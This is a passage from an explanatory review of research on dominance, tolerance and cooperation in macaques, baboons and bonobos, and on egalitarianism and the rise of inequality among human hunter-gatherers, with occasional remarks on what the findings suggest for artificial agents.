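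DeTroy and colleagues conclude that researchers have used "tolerant" to describe both a kind of social structure and a kind of behaviour. Bonobos may have fairly flat hierarchies yet be reluctant to gather around valuable food, while chimpanzees, which have stricter hierarchies, have fed together more readily in some group tests. Calling a species "tolerant" therefore does not establish whether equal power goes with sharing, which researchers would have to test.

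### What fighting, fleeing and grouping can produce

A family of computer models suggests that primates may not need learned or evolved rules for behaving in a hierarchy, even if a steep hierarchy does go with little reconciliation and with grooming directed at superiors.

The original model, DomWorld, contains simulated agents that stay in a group, fight and flee. Hemelrijk, Wantia and Isler (2008), in *Female Dominance over Males in Primates*, used it to study relations between the sexes. Each agent carries a number, its dominance value *D*, which stands for its capacity to win. The simulation then repeats a few steps:

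1. An agent with nobody close by looks further afield and moves towards the others.
2. When agent *i* comes within a set distance of agent *j*, the program draws a random number to decide whether *i* expects to win. The chance is *D*ᵢ/(*D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ). The agent attacks only if it expects to win.
3. A second draw with the same odds decides the fight.
4. The winner chases the loser a short way, the loser flees, and both dominance values change.

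The change makes winners more likely to win again and losers more likely to lose, an effect that biologists have found in animals from insects to primates. If *w* is 1 when *i* wins and 0 when it loses,

$$D_i \leftarrow D_i + s\left(w - \frac{D_i}{D_i + D_j}\right)$$

and *D*ⱼ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The number *s* is the intensity of aggression. A high value represents biting, and a low one represents threats and slaps.

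If two females both start with a dominance value of 16 and *s* is 0.8, one fight moves them to 16.4 and 15.6, and the winner's chance of winning their next fight rises from 50% to 51.25%. With *s* at 0.08, it rises to only 50.125%. Over thousands of encounters, the larger steps produce a steep hierarchy and the smaller ones a shallow one. At high intensity, losers also keep fleeing until the dominant agents occupy the centre of the group and the subordinates its edge.

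Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues added grooming to the model. An agent that expects to lose a fight may groom the other agent instead of attacking it, and is more likely to do so when anxious. Anxiety rises after a fight and with time since the last grooming, and grooming lowers it. The agents keep no record of who groomed them or whom they fought.

| | High intensity | Low intensity |
| --- | --- | --- |
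| Spread of dominance values (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Correlation between attacks given and received | −0.45 | 0.18 |
| Correlation between grooming and the partner's rank | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Conciliatory tendency | 7–17% | 16–22% |

At high intensity the simulated group looks despotic. Aggression goes one way, individuals groom their superiors, and opponents seldom reconcile. At low intensity the group looks much more tolerant, though the match is imperfect, since real tolerant macaques usually reconcile after 20% to 50% of fights. Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues had also adjusted the model until its high-intensity version groomed and reconciled about as often as despotic macaques do, so that agreement is not independent evidence. They also gave the low-intensity groups a larger share of males, as in nature, so intensity was not the only difference.

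They found what produced the patterns by removing rules one at a time. Agents groom those they expect to lose a fight against, who in a steep hierarchy are their superiors. When grooming no longer depended on the risk of defeat, agents stopped directing it up the hierarchy. Two agents that have just fought are anxious and still close together, so one is likely to groom the other soon. When agents interacted with random partners regardless of distance, the conciliatory tendency fell to between 0% and 5%.

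Even mutual aid in fights can arise this way. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez (2012), in *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights*, enlarged the group to 30 agents and made those near a fight more likely to act next. They counted a bystander's attack on one fighter as support for the other, as field researchers do. Agents ended up supporting those that had supported them, although none kept a record of who had helped it.

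DomWorld also predicts that females should rank higher relative to males in despotic groups than in egalitarian ones, because intense fights change dominance values so much that some females rise above some males. Hemelrijk and colleagues tested this on a scale where 0 means that every female ranks below every male and 1 means that every female ranks above every male. The median was 0.23 in 16 groups of despotic macaques and 0 in six groups of egalitarian ones. The grades rest mainly on relations among females, so the label "egalitarian" gives little information about relations between the sexes.

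The models show that simple rules are enough to produce these patterns, so the patterns alone are poor evidence of a norm. This does not prove that real monkeys follow such simple rules. The models also complicate the idea that unequal power shapes behaviour, because females that start out identical become unequal by fighting. The modellers choose how fiercely the females fight, so the models cannot explain why one species bites and another slaps.

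DomWorld helps separate the effects of disposition from those of role. Agents of the same sex all follow the same rules, and the highest-ranking one attacks more only because its dominance value is high. If two females swapped dominance values and places, they would also swap behaviour. A group can therefore look despotic even though no agent in it has a special disposition to dominate. The closest thing to a disposition in the model is intensity of aggression, which is the same for the lowest-ranking female as for the highest.

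### Cooperation and food-sharing in despotic groups

In April 2026 a large experiment contradicted the expectation that tolerant species cooperate more. Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026), in *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, studied 13 captive groups from six macaque species covering all four grades. In the main test, a string ran through loops on a platform that held two trays of food. If two monkeys pulled both ends at the same time, the platform moved within reach and each got a reward. If one pulled alone, the string came out. Any monkey in the group could take part, and each group had up to 600 trials.

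More despotic groups cooperated more successfully. Groups succeeded in 8% to 61% of trials, and the correlation between success and tolerance grade, adjusted for group size, was −0.85 across nine groups (89% credible interval −0.96 to −0.54).

However, the success rate counts trials, and a few keen pairs can account for most of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how many of the possible pairs of trained animals ever succeeded together:

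| Tolerance grade | Possible pairs that cooperated at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (most despotic) | 31.9% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 46.1% |
| 4 (most tolerant) | 88.8% |

In the despotic groups, a few pairs did much of the cooperating. Two animals were more likely to cooperate if they were kin, if they tolerated each other at the food trays, or if one was willing to deliver food to the other while getting none itself. Once the analysis accounted for such differences between pairs, tolerance grade had no clear effect of its own.

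Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that a steep hierarchy restricts an animal's choice of partners and so makes it depend more on the few it has. They built a simulation in which agents grow fond of those that groom them. In many of the simulation's settings, steep hierarchies produced fewer but more stable bonds, mostly between neighbours in rank. This fits the theory of reciprocity, since neighbours in rank have similar power and a stable bond means they keep meeting.

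The experiment's weaknesses affect the count of pairs as much as the success rate. The three grade 4 groups had only four, five and six animals, while the grade 1 groups had 25, 30 and about 170. Five monkeys make at most ten pairs, and over hundreds of trials most of those pairs could easily succeed once just by meeting at the string by chance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that pairs in larger groups were less likely to cooperate. The correlation of −0.85 adjusts for group size, but with only nine groups, and the most tolerant ones also the smallest, the adjustment can do little to separate the effect of tolerance from that of group size.

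Low participation is another problem. The analysis excludes one rhesus group because so few of its members took part, and only about 9% of the Japanese macaque group did. If low-ranking monkeys avoid the apparatus because they fear an attack, that is also a failure of cooperation, and the success rate only partly reflects it.

A comparison within a single species found the opposite. Japanese macaques are a grade 1 species, but those on the island of Awaji are so tolerant that they sit side by side to eat food laid out in the shape of letters. Osaka University's *Awajishima macaques* (2019) describes a study in which this population solved a cooperative task and a less tolerant population of Japanese macaques did not. The study compared only two populations, but it avoided most of the differences between species.

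Food-sharing does not fit the grades any better. In *Dominance style only partially predicts differences in neophobia and social tolerance*, Amici, Widdig and colleagues (2020) tested one free-living group from each grade. They scattered slices of banana or sweet potato over a 4 m by 4 m square of ground 60 times per group and recorded which animals got any.

| Group | Grade | Hierarchy steepness (adjusted) | Average share of group that got food |
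| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese macaques, Koshima | 1 | 0.255 | 8% |
| Long-tailed macaques, Kuala Lumpur | 2 | 0.259 | 36% |
| Barbary macaques, Gibraltar | 3 | 0.234 | 12% |
| Moor macaques, Sulawesi | 4 | 0.163 | 11% |

Amici and colleagues report that more animals got food in groups with steeper hierarchies, the opposite of what they had predicted. Higher rank helped animals get food to the same extent in all four groups, although the researchers had expected it to matter less in the tolerant ones.

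The rank result is the more convincing of the two. The finding about steepness depends on the long-tailed macaques. Among the other groups, the one with the steepest hierarchy had the lowest share of animals eating. The long-tailed macaques live among people in Kuala Lumpur and may have had less reason to compete. The statistical test also treated 240 feeding sessions as independent observations, although there were only four groups and so only four values of steepness. The study is good evidence that the grades do not reliably predict food-sharing, but its evidence that despotism promotes sharing is weak.

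Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar test with peanuts in 11 of their groups. Again, a larger share of members tended to feed together in the more despotic groups, though this share varied a lot within grades.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Related species are not independent cases. Crested, Tonkean and moor macaques are all grade 4 species that live on Sulawesi and descend from a recent common ancestor. They may all be tolerant because that ancestor was. If so, they provide one piece of evidence about the causes of tolerance, not three.

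The study of female dominance by Hemelrijk and colleagues shows how comparing species can mislead without a correction for shared ancestry. Across 22 primate species, females seemed to have more power where males were not much heavier than females, and body size accounted for 27% of the variation. After the correction, it accounted for almost none, because the apparent relationship had come from lemurs, a single branch of the family tree in which females are both powerful and about as large as males. Female power was also linked to the proportion of males in the group, as DomWorld had predicted, and this link weakened but remained after the same correction.

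Captivity changes behaviour as well. Captive crested macaques returned aggression in 51% to 56% of encounters, about twice as often as the wild macaques Duboscq and colleagues observed. Over half of the captive animals' aggressive encounters involved hitting, grabbing or pushing, compared with about a tenth in the wild. Part of this gap may arise because the captive figures cover only unrelated animals. Captive monkeys also cannot leave their group, so experiments on them compare power structures only where subordinates have the least bargaining power.

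The traits that define the grades do not always change together. When Duboscq and colleagues compared field studies across the genus, bites became rarer from grade 1 to grade 4, while retaliation and reconciliation became more common. Steepness varied so much within grades, and even within species, that it showed no clear trend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak link between steepness and grade in whole groups, and a stronger one (−0.61) among adult females alone. This is a problem for any claim that unequal power causes the other traits, because steepness is the scheme's most direct measure of unequal power. The severity of aggression follows the grades more closely, as expected if DomWorld's causal order is right.

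Silvere and colleagues argue that the 18 traits need not lie on a single scale. *Where do we stand with the covariation framework in primate societies?* (Thierry, 2022) also discusses how the links between traits can break.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that despotic macaque species fight more dangerously, retaliate less and reconcile less than tolerant ones. It does not support the claim that they cooperate less or share less food. They probably cooperate with a narrower range of partners. Both the string test, in which the tolerant groups were tiny, and grooming data support this. In the 12 groups for which Bhattacharjee and colleagues had grooming records, grooming was more reciprocal in the tolerant species. The wild crested macaque females groomed many partners, and small group size cannot explain this because they lived in groups of about 60 and 80. Duboscq and colleagues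 note that rhesus females spread their grooming less evenly.

For artificial agents, this suggests looking at who cooperates with whom as well as how often. A group with very unequal power could have a high average rate of cooperation because a few well-matched partners work together constantly while everyone else is shut out. Comparing species cannot show whether the group's members would behave differently under another power structure, because species differ in both genes and upbringing. More direct evidence comes from cases in which the animals stayed the same but their circumstances changed, such as macaques that learned from another species.

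## Primate groups whose power balance or company changed

When an animal treats its companions differently from one year to the next, something other than a change in its genes must be responsible. Power may have shifted because a strong animal disappeared or weak ones joined forces. The animal may have new companions and be copying or adapting to them. Or its surroundings may have changed so that different behavior now works better. Events in the wild tend to change several of these at once, which makes the few experiments especially useful.

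### Young rhesus macaques with tolerant companions

In *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience*, de Waal and Johanowicz (1993) housed juvenile rhesus macaques, which belong to the most despotic grade, with juvenile stumptailed macaques for five months. Stumptails made good tutors because they reconcile after fights at a high rate, however close their relationship with the opponent, as de Waal and Ren (1988) had found when comparing the two species. A control group of rhesus macaques of the same ages and sexes went through the same procedure without meeting any stumptails.

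The rhesus subjects tripled the share of fights they reconciled. The difference from the controls emerged gradually over the five months and remained after the researchers took the stumptails away. The control group makes it unlikely that growing up or living in the test housing caused the change. A general rise in sociability doesn't explain it either, since grooming declined over time. Aggression also declined, so the remaining fights may have been milder and easier to reconcile.

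After the stumptails left, the rhesus macaques had only their own species for company and still reconciled more. Behavior that persists after a change of partners is one sign of a disposition. However, the remaining macaques had all spent five months with stumptails, so each may have kept reconciling because the others still responded. Moving one of them into an ordinary rhesus group would be a harder test.

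### A baboon troop after its most aggressive males died

Female olive baboons stay in the troop they were born in, while males leave at puberty and compete for rank elsewhere. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes Forest Troop in Kenya. In the early 1980s, about half of its males began visiting a tourist lodge's garbage pit at dawn, where they had to compete with another troop for food. These males were more aggressive than the ones that stayed away, but on average they ranked no higher. In 1983, infected meat in the pit started a tuberculosis outbreak. By 1986 it had killed all the males that fed there, who made up 46% of Forest Troop's adult males, but no other member of the troop.

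The survivors were unusually mild. Researchers then stopped recording the troop's behaviour until 1993. All the adult males in the troop by then had joined since 1986. Sapolsky and Share compared the new males' behaviour in 1993–96 with that of males in Talek Troop, about 50 km away, and with records of Forest Troop from before the outbreak.

The new males still had a hierarchy. They were involved in aggression about as often as males in the comparison groups, and the top male still kept his position for about a year. But they treated low-ranking males differently. In the comparison groups, about 80% of dominance encounters were between males more than two ranks apart. The higher-ranking male nearly always won these, so they were closer to harassment than to competition. In Forest Troop this share was significantly smaller, and males far down the hierarchy won such encounters more often.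 Males also attacked females less and exchanged more grooming with them. Before the outbreak, low-ranking males had raised stress hormone levels, but in 1993–96 they did not. Sapolsky and Share never saw two males reconcile in any of the troops, so the baboons had not learned to reconcile as the young rhesus macaques had.

To find out how newcomers learned the troop's norms, Sapolsky and Share compared five males that joined Forest Troop with 12 that joined the comparison groups. New arrivals attacked females and pushed them off feeding sites as often in Forest Troop as in the other groups, which is evidence against the idea that less aggressive males had chosen to join Forest Troop. Resident males were also no gentler to newcomers there than elsewhere. But Forest Troop's females groomed newcomers sooner than females in the other groups did and spent more time near them, and they were no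 less friendly just after a newcomer had been aggressive.

Sapolsky and Share concluded that the newcomers had probably either copied the resident males or become less aggressive because the females were friendly to them. The data contain no evidence that the troop rewarded mild males or punished aggressive ones. The troop's way of life outlasted the males that started it, but without evidence of punishment it does not clearly qualify as a norm.

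The main rival explanation is that the outbreak left about two females for every male, so males had less reason to compete for mates and were less able to bully females. Sapolsky and Share checked this against five published studies of troops with at least as many females per male. On every measure they could compare, those troops looked like ordinary ones. This weakens the explanation, although each measure came from only one or two of the studies. The shortage of males in Forest Troop also never ended, so it is unknown whether its mild habits would have survived a return to normal numbers. The commentary *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* points out that it is hard to determine from a single study without an experiment how the habits passed to new males.

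### Removing the animals that stop fights

In a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques in the US state of Georgia, three adult males and the top-ranking female did most of the policing. They stepped into other animals' fights, often without taking sides, and calmed or ended them. In *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) tested how this policing affected the rest of the group. About once every two weeks, on a randomly chosen day, they confined the three males indoors for ten hours. They left the female in the group because removing her might have disrupted the ranking of the other females.

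With the males away, the others attacked and bit more often, and additional attackers were more likely to join fights. The average share of an animal's fights that ended in friendly contact fell from 25% to 17%. The three males and the female had intervened effectively in fewer than a fifth of fights, so their presence probably deterred aggression as well.

The removals also affected friendly relations. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) counted each animal's grooming and play partners. The absence of three males reduces the number of possible partners, so the researchers deleted those males from the records of ordinary days before making the comparison. The remaining animals still had fewer partners on removal days. They also sat in tighter cliques, staying near the companions of their existing companions.

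The evidence does not fit well with the idea that the remaining animals were fighting over the vacant top ranks. Such fighting should have led victims to hit back more and low-ranking animals to challenge their superiors, but retaliation did not change, and subordinates started fewer attacks on higher-ranking animals than before. Aggression also did not rise when vets removed a sick, low-ranking female, which suggests that losing just any group member is not disruptive. This was a weak control, because she was one animal and the experiment removed three of the group's four adult males. Losing that many might unsettle a group whether or not they policed it. The experiment also covered only one group.

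The result contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, that groups become more peaceful as power becomes more equal. Removing the strongest animals freed middle-ranking animals to use their advantage over those below them, rather than equalising the rest of the group. The drop in challenges from subordinates suggests the remaining hierarchy became stricter. Flack and colleagues argue that effective policing in this species depends on very unequal power, which lets a few animals intervene successfully. The rhesus study *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* suggests that policing may stabilise only societies where power is similarly unequal. Policing might also help explain why pigtailed macaques reconcile so much more than other despotic species, since reconciliation fell by about a third without the three males.

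### Female coalitions among bonobos

Weaker animals can also gain power by joining forces, without any strong animal leaving. Male bonobos are larger than females, but females often make them give way. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 years of records from six wild communities. Females won 61% of 1,786 conflicts with males. The figure ranged from 18% in one community in 2016 to 100% in another in 1998.

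Surbeck and colleagues used this variation to test three explanations for female power, and the data supported only one, that females gain power through coalitions. Females won more one-on-one conflicts and outranked more males in the communities and years in which they attacked together more often, so males seem to have given way even to females that were acting alone at the time. Males were the targets of 85% of the joint attacks. Females did not have more power in groups with a larger proportion of males, contrary to the DomWorld simulation's prediction. Nor did they have more power in communities where several females often showed signs of fertility at once, which should make it harder for one male to monopolise them.

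The evidence for coalitions comes from only 15 community-years in five communities, and the result was less certain when the statistical model allowed the effect to differ between communities (p = 0.059). The direction of cause is also unclear, because females that already win most of their conflicts may be more willing to form coalitions against males. Coalition rates varied more between communities than within them, so the study mostly compares different animals, as the macaque species comparisons do.

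Female coalitions do not necessarily make a group more equal. In the Kokoalongo community in 2020, every adult female outranked every male, so power had shifted to the females but was still unequal. Surbeck and colleagues note that researchers still know little about how such shifts affect individual bonobos. Studies disagree about whether a female's access to food depends on her rank.

The female coalitions may come closer to enforcing a norm than anything in the other cases. At Wamba, a site outside the main dataset, females mostly attacked together after a male was aggressive towards an adult female. Elsewhere, observers often could not identify what set off an attack. Serious harm seems uncommon. Of 57 joint attacks on males in two communities between 2016 and 2018, at most two caused injuries. Males sometimes stayed away from the community for days or weeks after an attack.

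### Rhesus macaques when shade became scarce

In September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63% of the vegetation on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico where about 1,500 rhesus macaques live. Temperatures in the open now often exceed 40°C, and shade is about 7°C cooler. In *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties* (2024), Testard, Shergold and colleagues expected the monkeys to fight over the remaining shade, because rhesus macaques are very despotic and animals often compete harder when a resource is scarce.

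They found the opposite in records of 790 adults from seven groups between 2013 and 2022. Their main measure, the likelihood that a monkey was within two metres of another, rose on average from 0.18 before the hurricane to 0.58 in 2018. It then fell but stayed above its old level for all five years after the storm. Aggression fell, and grooming did not consistently increase, so the monkeys tolerated one another more without clearly becoming closer friends.

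The hurricane changed which behaviour was rewarded. The number of companions a monkey had did not predict its survival before the hurricane, but afterwards a monkey with about 13 more companions than another had a 42% lower risk of dying. Companionship in the afternoon, when shade matters most, predicted survival better than companionship in the morning.

The monkeys' tolerance spread beyond the few shady places where it was rewarded. After the storm, they were close together in the cool of the morning nearly twice as often as before, and 41% of the close contacts recorded in 2019 took place in the open. Crowding into shade therefore does not fully explain the change. The deaths of intolerant monkeys do not account for it either. *Rhesus macaques build new social connections after a natural disaster* (Testard, Larson and colleagues, 2021) found that the monkeys that had been most isolated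 before the storm gained the most connections after it.

Part of the increase may have been a general reaction to disaster. The review *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change* describes short-term increases in contact among dolphins and fairy-wrens after similar events, and the macaques' tolerance was highest in the first year. There was also no comparison population that escaped the storm. Massen, an outside researcher whom Daniel (2024) interviewed for NPR, warned against overestimating the monkeys' flexibility and said the mechanism behind it was unknown.

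Scarcity made the agents in Gathering more aggressive, but not the monkeys. One possible reason is that eating an apple leaves less for others, while a monkey sitting in the shade does not use it up. Chasing a rival away in 40°C heat also takes a lot of effort. If so, the effect of scarcity depends on whether animals can share the resource without losing much. Testard and colleagues measured closeness and aggression, not how steep the hierarchies were, so a change in power could have contributed, though their results can be explained without one.

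### What remained when the cause was gone

These five cases differ in which cause they test best, and in whether that cause later went away.

| Case | Cause it tests best | Other causes that may have contributed | How long the change lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young rhesus macaques with stumptails | Company | Milder fights | Continued after the stumptails left |
| Forest Troop baboons | Company | Power, because males remained scarce | At least ten years |
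| Pigtailed macaques without their policing males | Power | Company, because three adult males were missing | Only tested for ten hours at a time |
| Bonobo coalitions | Power | Other differences between communities | Varied from year to year |
| Cayo Santiago macaques | Ecology | A general reaction to disaster | At least five years, with shade still scarce |

Long-lasting behaviour doesn't by itself show a disposition, because its cause may have lasted too. On Cayo Santiago the shade never fully came back, so the monkeys had the same reason to be tolerant in 2022 as in 2018. Only the two experiments reversed the change that had altered the monkeys' behaviour. The young rhesus macaques kept reconciling after they were separated from the stumptails, while the pigtailed macaques behaved differently depending on whether their policing males were present that day.

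This does not prove that company has a more lasting effect than power. The rhesus macaques were juveniles and had five months to change, whereas the pigtailed group was without its males for only ten hours at a time. If the pigtailed group had spent months without them, it might have developed habits that lasted after the males returned.

The speed of a change can also indicate whether animals learned the new behavior. Sapolsky and Share mention an experiment in which researchers moved female baboons between two species with different social structures. The females adopted the new structure within hours, which suggests that they could already behave in either way and responded to their new position. The young rhesus macaques changed gradually, which is consistent with learning.

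None of these studies tested whether an animal that dominated others for years goes on exploiting them after it loses power. The closest natural test would be to follow males that grew up in Forest Troop after they moved to ordinary troops. Sapolsky and Share expected that a lone male who kept his mild habits would be at a disadvantage there, but that two who arrived together and stayed mild towards each other might do better than the other males.

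## Equality and domination in human societies

Comparing human societies avoids one weakness of the macaque comparison, because people live under very different power structures but all belong to one species. *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki, 2022) describes both extremes among people who did not depend on farming. In the 1950s, Ju/'hoansi (or !Kung) leaders in one area of the Kalahari desert could not coerce anyone and mostly voiced what the group had agreed. In the 1500s, the Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly on fish and other aquatic food, had a hereditary ruler who collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages.

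### Followers who dominate their leaders

Boehm, who coined the term "reverse dominance", thought that societies like the Ju/'hoansi did have a hierarchy, with the rank and file on top. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, he attributes the apparent lack of hierarchy to "followers' dominating their leaders rather than vice versa". His view, set out in a 1993 paper in *Current Anthropology*, departed from anthropologists' long-held assumption that these societies were equal because nothing in them created a hierarchy.

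His evidence came from published accounts of dozens of small societies around the world, including some that did not live by hunting and gathering. He looked at how people responded when someone became bossy or boastful, and found sanctions of increasing severity. People criticised or ridiculed the offender, or ignored his orders. If that failed, they could depose him, move away from him or kill him. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* gives much the same list.

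Ridicule can begin before anyone has misbehaved. A Ju/'hoansi man told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of game comes to think of himself as a chief, so the others call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle". This is a norm in the full sense, with punishment for breaking it, which most of the primate studies could not show.

The milder sanctions may also make the severe ones possible. Killing a bully is dangerous for anyone who cannot count on the others' support. Laughing at him is much safer, and it lets people find out who else resents him. Such a step would also help agents that learn by trial and error, which are unlikely to discover a coalition by all happening to attack at once.

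Some scholars disputed Boehm's interpretation, including in the comments published with the paper. Boehm later linked this to scholars' habit of looking for human ancestors who were "just naturally equal". One disagreement was over whether people keep their groups equal on purpose. *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* contrasts active resistance to domination with ecological explanations, in which people share because sharing spreads risk and cooperation benefits them. Boehm answered that egalitarian behaviour occurs in many environments, so no single environment can explain it.

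Another disagreement was about whether resistance has to be collective. In a 1994 response to Boehm, Erdal and Whiten described "counter-dominance", in which individuals refuse to let others dominate them. Enough stubborn individuals could keep a group equal without forming a coalition that rules it. By Boehm's own later account, his general hypothesis became widely accepted.

The survey could not settle either question. A society can look the same whether its members are afraid to bully others or have no wish to. People in hierarchical societies also mock and desert their leaders, so finding these sanctions in egalitarian societies does not prove that they keep those societies equal. Boehm's later choice of cases has a similar problem. Singh and Glowacki note that he left settled, hierarchical hunter-gatherers out of a database of 150 societies because he did not think they resembled early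 humans.

The accounts are better evidence about what people want, since there would be little need to punish domination if nobody in these societies attempted it. Boehm (2001) holds in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that people "can be quite egalitarian" and also "be quite despotic". Ryan Earley, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2000), describes its picture of human nature as a tug-of-war in which the urge to dominate competes with moral codes and resentment of being dominated. On this view, a group can keep an egalitarian norm for generations even though many of its members would take charge if the others let them.

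### Weapons, exits and food

If people are as keen to dominate one another as other apes are, something must have made it harder for the strong to do so. In a 1982 paper, James Woodburn, an anthropologist who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, pointed to hunting weapons. Any man could use them to ambush another or kill him in his sleep, so strength gave little protection.

In *Zoon politikon*, Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019) made weapons part of a broader account of human political evolution. Power among chimpanzees depends on physical prowess. Among early humans, lethal weapons and people's growing dependence on one another undermined that kind of power. Leaders who could not force others to obey had to persuade them. Gintis and colleagues argue that selection then favoured people who were good with language and politics.

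The two players in Gathering had equal weapons and still shot each other, though neither had anyone to form a coalition with. Weapons may remove the strongest individual's advantage without giving anyone a reason to be peaceful.

Weapons also cannot explain why some recent societies are much more unequal than others, since hunter-gatherers who kept slaves had lethal weapons too. Gintis and colleagues argue that authoritarian leaders returned when people began to accumulate material wealth. One likely reason is that a rich leader can reward armed supporters, whose weapons then protect him instead of threatening him.

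People can also escape a bully by moving away. This is easier for mobile hunter-gatherers, who have few possessions and can often join another band. Domination may also lead people to become mobile in the first place. Singh and Glowacki cite herders who did so to escape political domination, and suspect that some hunter-gatherers did the same.

Food affects both the need to share and the ability to refuse. When food is sparse and unpredictable, sharing works as insurance, because today's successful hunter may need someone else's meat tomorrow. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* lists this as one reason to think that many early societies were egalitarian. Game that roams over a large area is also hard to keep from others. In *The Evolution of Inequality*, Mattison, Smith and colleagues argue that lasting inequality depends on whether wealth is practical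 to defend and can be passed on.

### Where hunter-gatherers became unequal

The Pacific coast of North America is a good place to test these ideas because its peoples did not farm but differed greatly in how equal they were. Many societies on the Northwest Coast had hereditary elites, commoners and slaves, while communities in much of California were relatively egalitarian. Smith and Codding (2021) compared 89 societies along this coast in *Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies*. They measured inequality by combining social ranking, unequal access to food and the presence of slavery. They then looked for the features that best predicted it, while accounting for similarities between neighbouring and historically related societies.

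Inequality was greater where people relied on and owned concentrated supplies of aquatic food, mainly salmon, and lower where they relied on wild plants. Population pressure, the difficulty of coordinating large groups and conflict between groups had little or no relationship with inequality.

Smith and Codding (2026), in *Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, later reviewed six explanations for the same region:

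- food surplus and storage
- population pressure
- population size
- warfare
- the need for someone to manage collective action
- control of resources by part of the group

Only the last received robust support, and only for food supplies that are dense, predictable and concentrated in a few places. Storage is absent, even though anthropologists have often treated it as the origin of inequality. Many Californians lived on nuts and acorns and stored food in baskets, and Ju/'hoansi hunters kept dried meat for weeks or months. The ability to store food doesn't give anyone power if others can gather their own.

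A family that controls a good salmon-fishing site can offer others access in return for labour and loyalty. As with the staying incentive, how much the family can demand depends on what those people would get elsewhere. If equally good sites are free nearby, it can demand very little. *The Marginal Utility of Inequality* (Wilson and Codding, 2021) likewise proposes that material inequality within a group requires both land of uneven quality and surroundings that make it hard to leave.

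Population growth can make leaving a worse option before a ruling class is visible, much as in Powers and Lehmann's simulation. *The economics of early inequality* describes a possible case on Santa Rosa Island, off southern California, where researchers date the emergence of chiefdoms to about 1,300 years ago. Skeletons from 2,200 to 1,000 years ago show increasing signs of poor health, and men became shorter. The paper proposes that better fishhooks and plank canoes had allowed the region's population to grow. It also reports that larger local groups in a sample of 157 foraging societies were more likely to claim ownership of places where people gathered plants or aquatic food, but not of hunting grounds.

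Part of the correlation behind the salmon explanation may come from how Smith and Codding defined inequality, because owning the best fishing sites is nearly the same thing as having unequal access to food. The timing is also a problem. Smith and Codding (2023), in *Dimensions, Links, and Scales in the Behavioral Ecology of Inequality*, acknowledge that people on this coast caught salmon long before they developed property rights and hereditary inequality. Salmon may therefore have made hierarchy possible, but something else must have started it.

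The well-documented emergence of inequality at Bridge River, a village in British Columbia, does not fit the regional pattern. *Emergence of persistent institutionalized inequality* reports that lasting inequality appeared there about 1,200 to 1,300 years ago, when the population was crowded and the salmon supply was fluctuating. Smith and Codding's explanation, by contrast, involves a predictable supply and gives no role to crowding. One hypothesis in the Bridge River paper is that heads of households used displays of prestige to attract and keep members. If so, leaders there began by competing for followers, and the strong did not simply impose the resulting inequality.

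The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow give culture a larger role. In *Many Seasons Ago*, they point out that most Californians were good at fishing, yet many still lived mainly on nuts and acorns. They think neighbouring peoples on this coast developed opposing values, and that some rejected slavery. The society people wanted may therefore have partly determined what they ate. A comparison of societies at one period can't rule this out, because salmon and inequality would be correlated either way.

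### How equal were early societies?

Many researchers believe that people lived in small, mobile and fairly equal bands until around 12,000 years ago. Singh and Glowacki argue that this picture relies too heavily on a few recent societies. Farmers and states had already taken over many of the richest environments, such as the Nile valley, and had changed the hunter-gatherers who remained. For example, reports from the 1920s and 1950s suggest that Ju/'hoansi leaders inherited their position and were considered the owners of waterholes. Their authority weakened after herding peoples moved into the area in the 1920s and the herders' headmen took control with the state's backing. Some of the equality that later anthropologists saw may therefore have resulted from outside domination.

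Singh and Glowacki also list 34 regions with settled or partly settled hunter-gatherers, and mark 17 of them as having substantial differences in wealth, fixed status hierarchies or coercive rulers. Settling down therefore does not always lead to inequality, at least not of a kind that leaves evidence.

Such societies could have been rare and still held a large share of all people. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of land, 499 with 10 to 16 people per 100 km², as among the Ju/'hoansi, and one with 2,500, as among the most crowded foragers of New Guinea. The crowded patch would hold a quarter of all people if the other patches had 16 per 100 km², and a third if they had 10.

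There is little direct evidence of very ancient inequality. Most of the 17 unequal examples date from the last 11,700 years. Some older graves in Europe contain lavish goods, but archaeologists disagree about what the goods mean, and most of these graves are less than 35,000 years old. *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* concludes that lasting inequality was rare in the archaeological record before then, though short episodes may have been more common than researchers have documented. Rising seas have covered many of the ancient coasts where Singh and Glowacki would expect to find inequality, so little can be inferred from the lack of evidence there.

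Wengrow and Graeber, in *Farewell to the childhood of man*, suggest another explanation for the graves and monuments. Hunter-gatherers in the strongly seasonal environments of the last ice age may have deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality. The practices of more recent peoples give this idea some support. Several Arctic and Alaskan groups spent the summer in small mobile camps and the winter in large settled villages. On the North American Plains, military societies enforced order during buffalo hunts, war raids and tribal gatherings. The archaeological record can show that people gathered and built things together, but it is much weaker evidence that people chose their political system deliberately.

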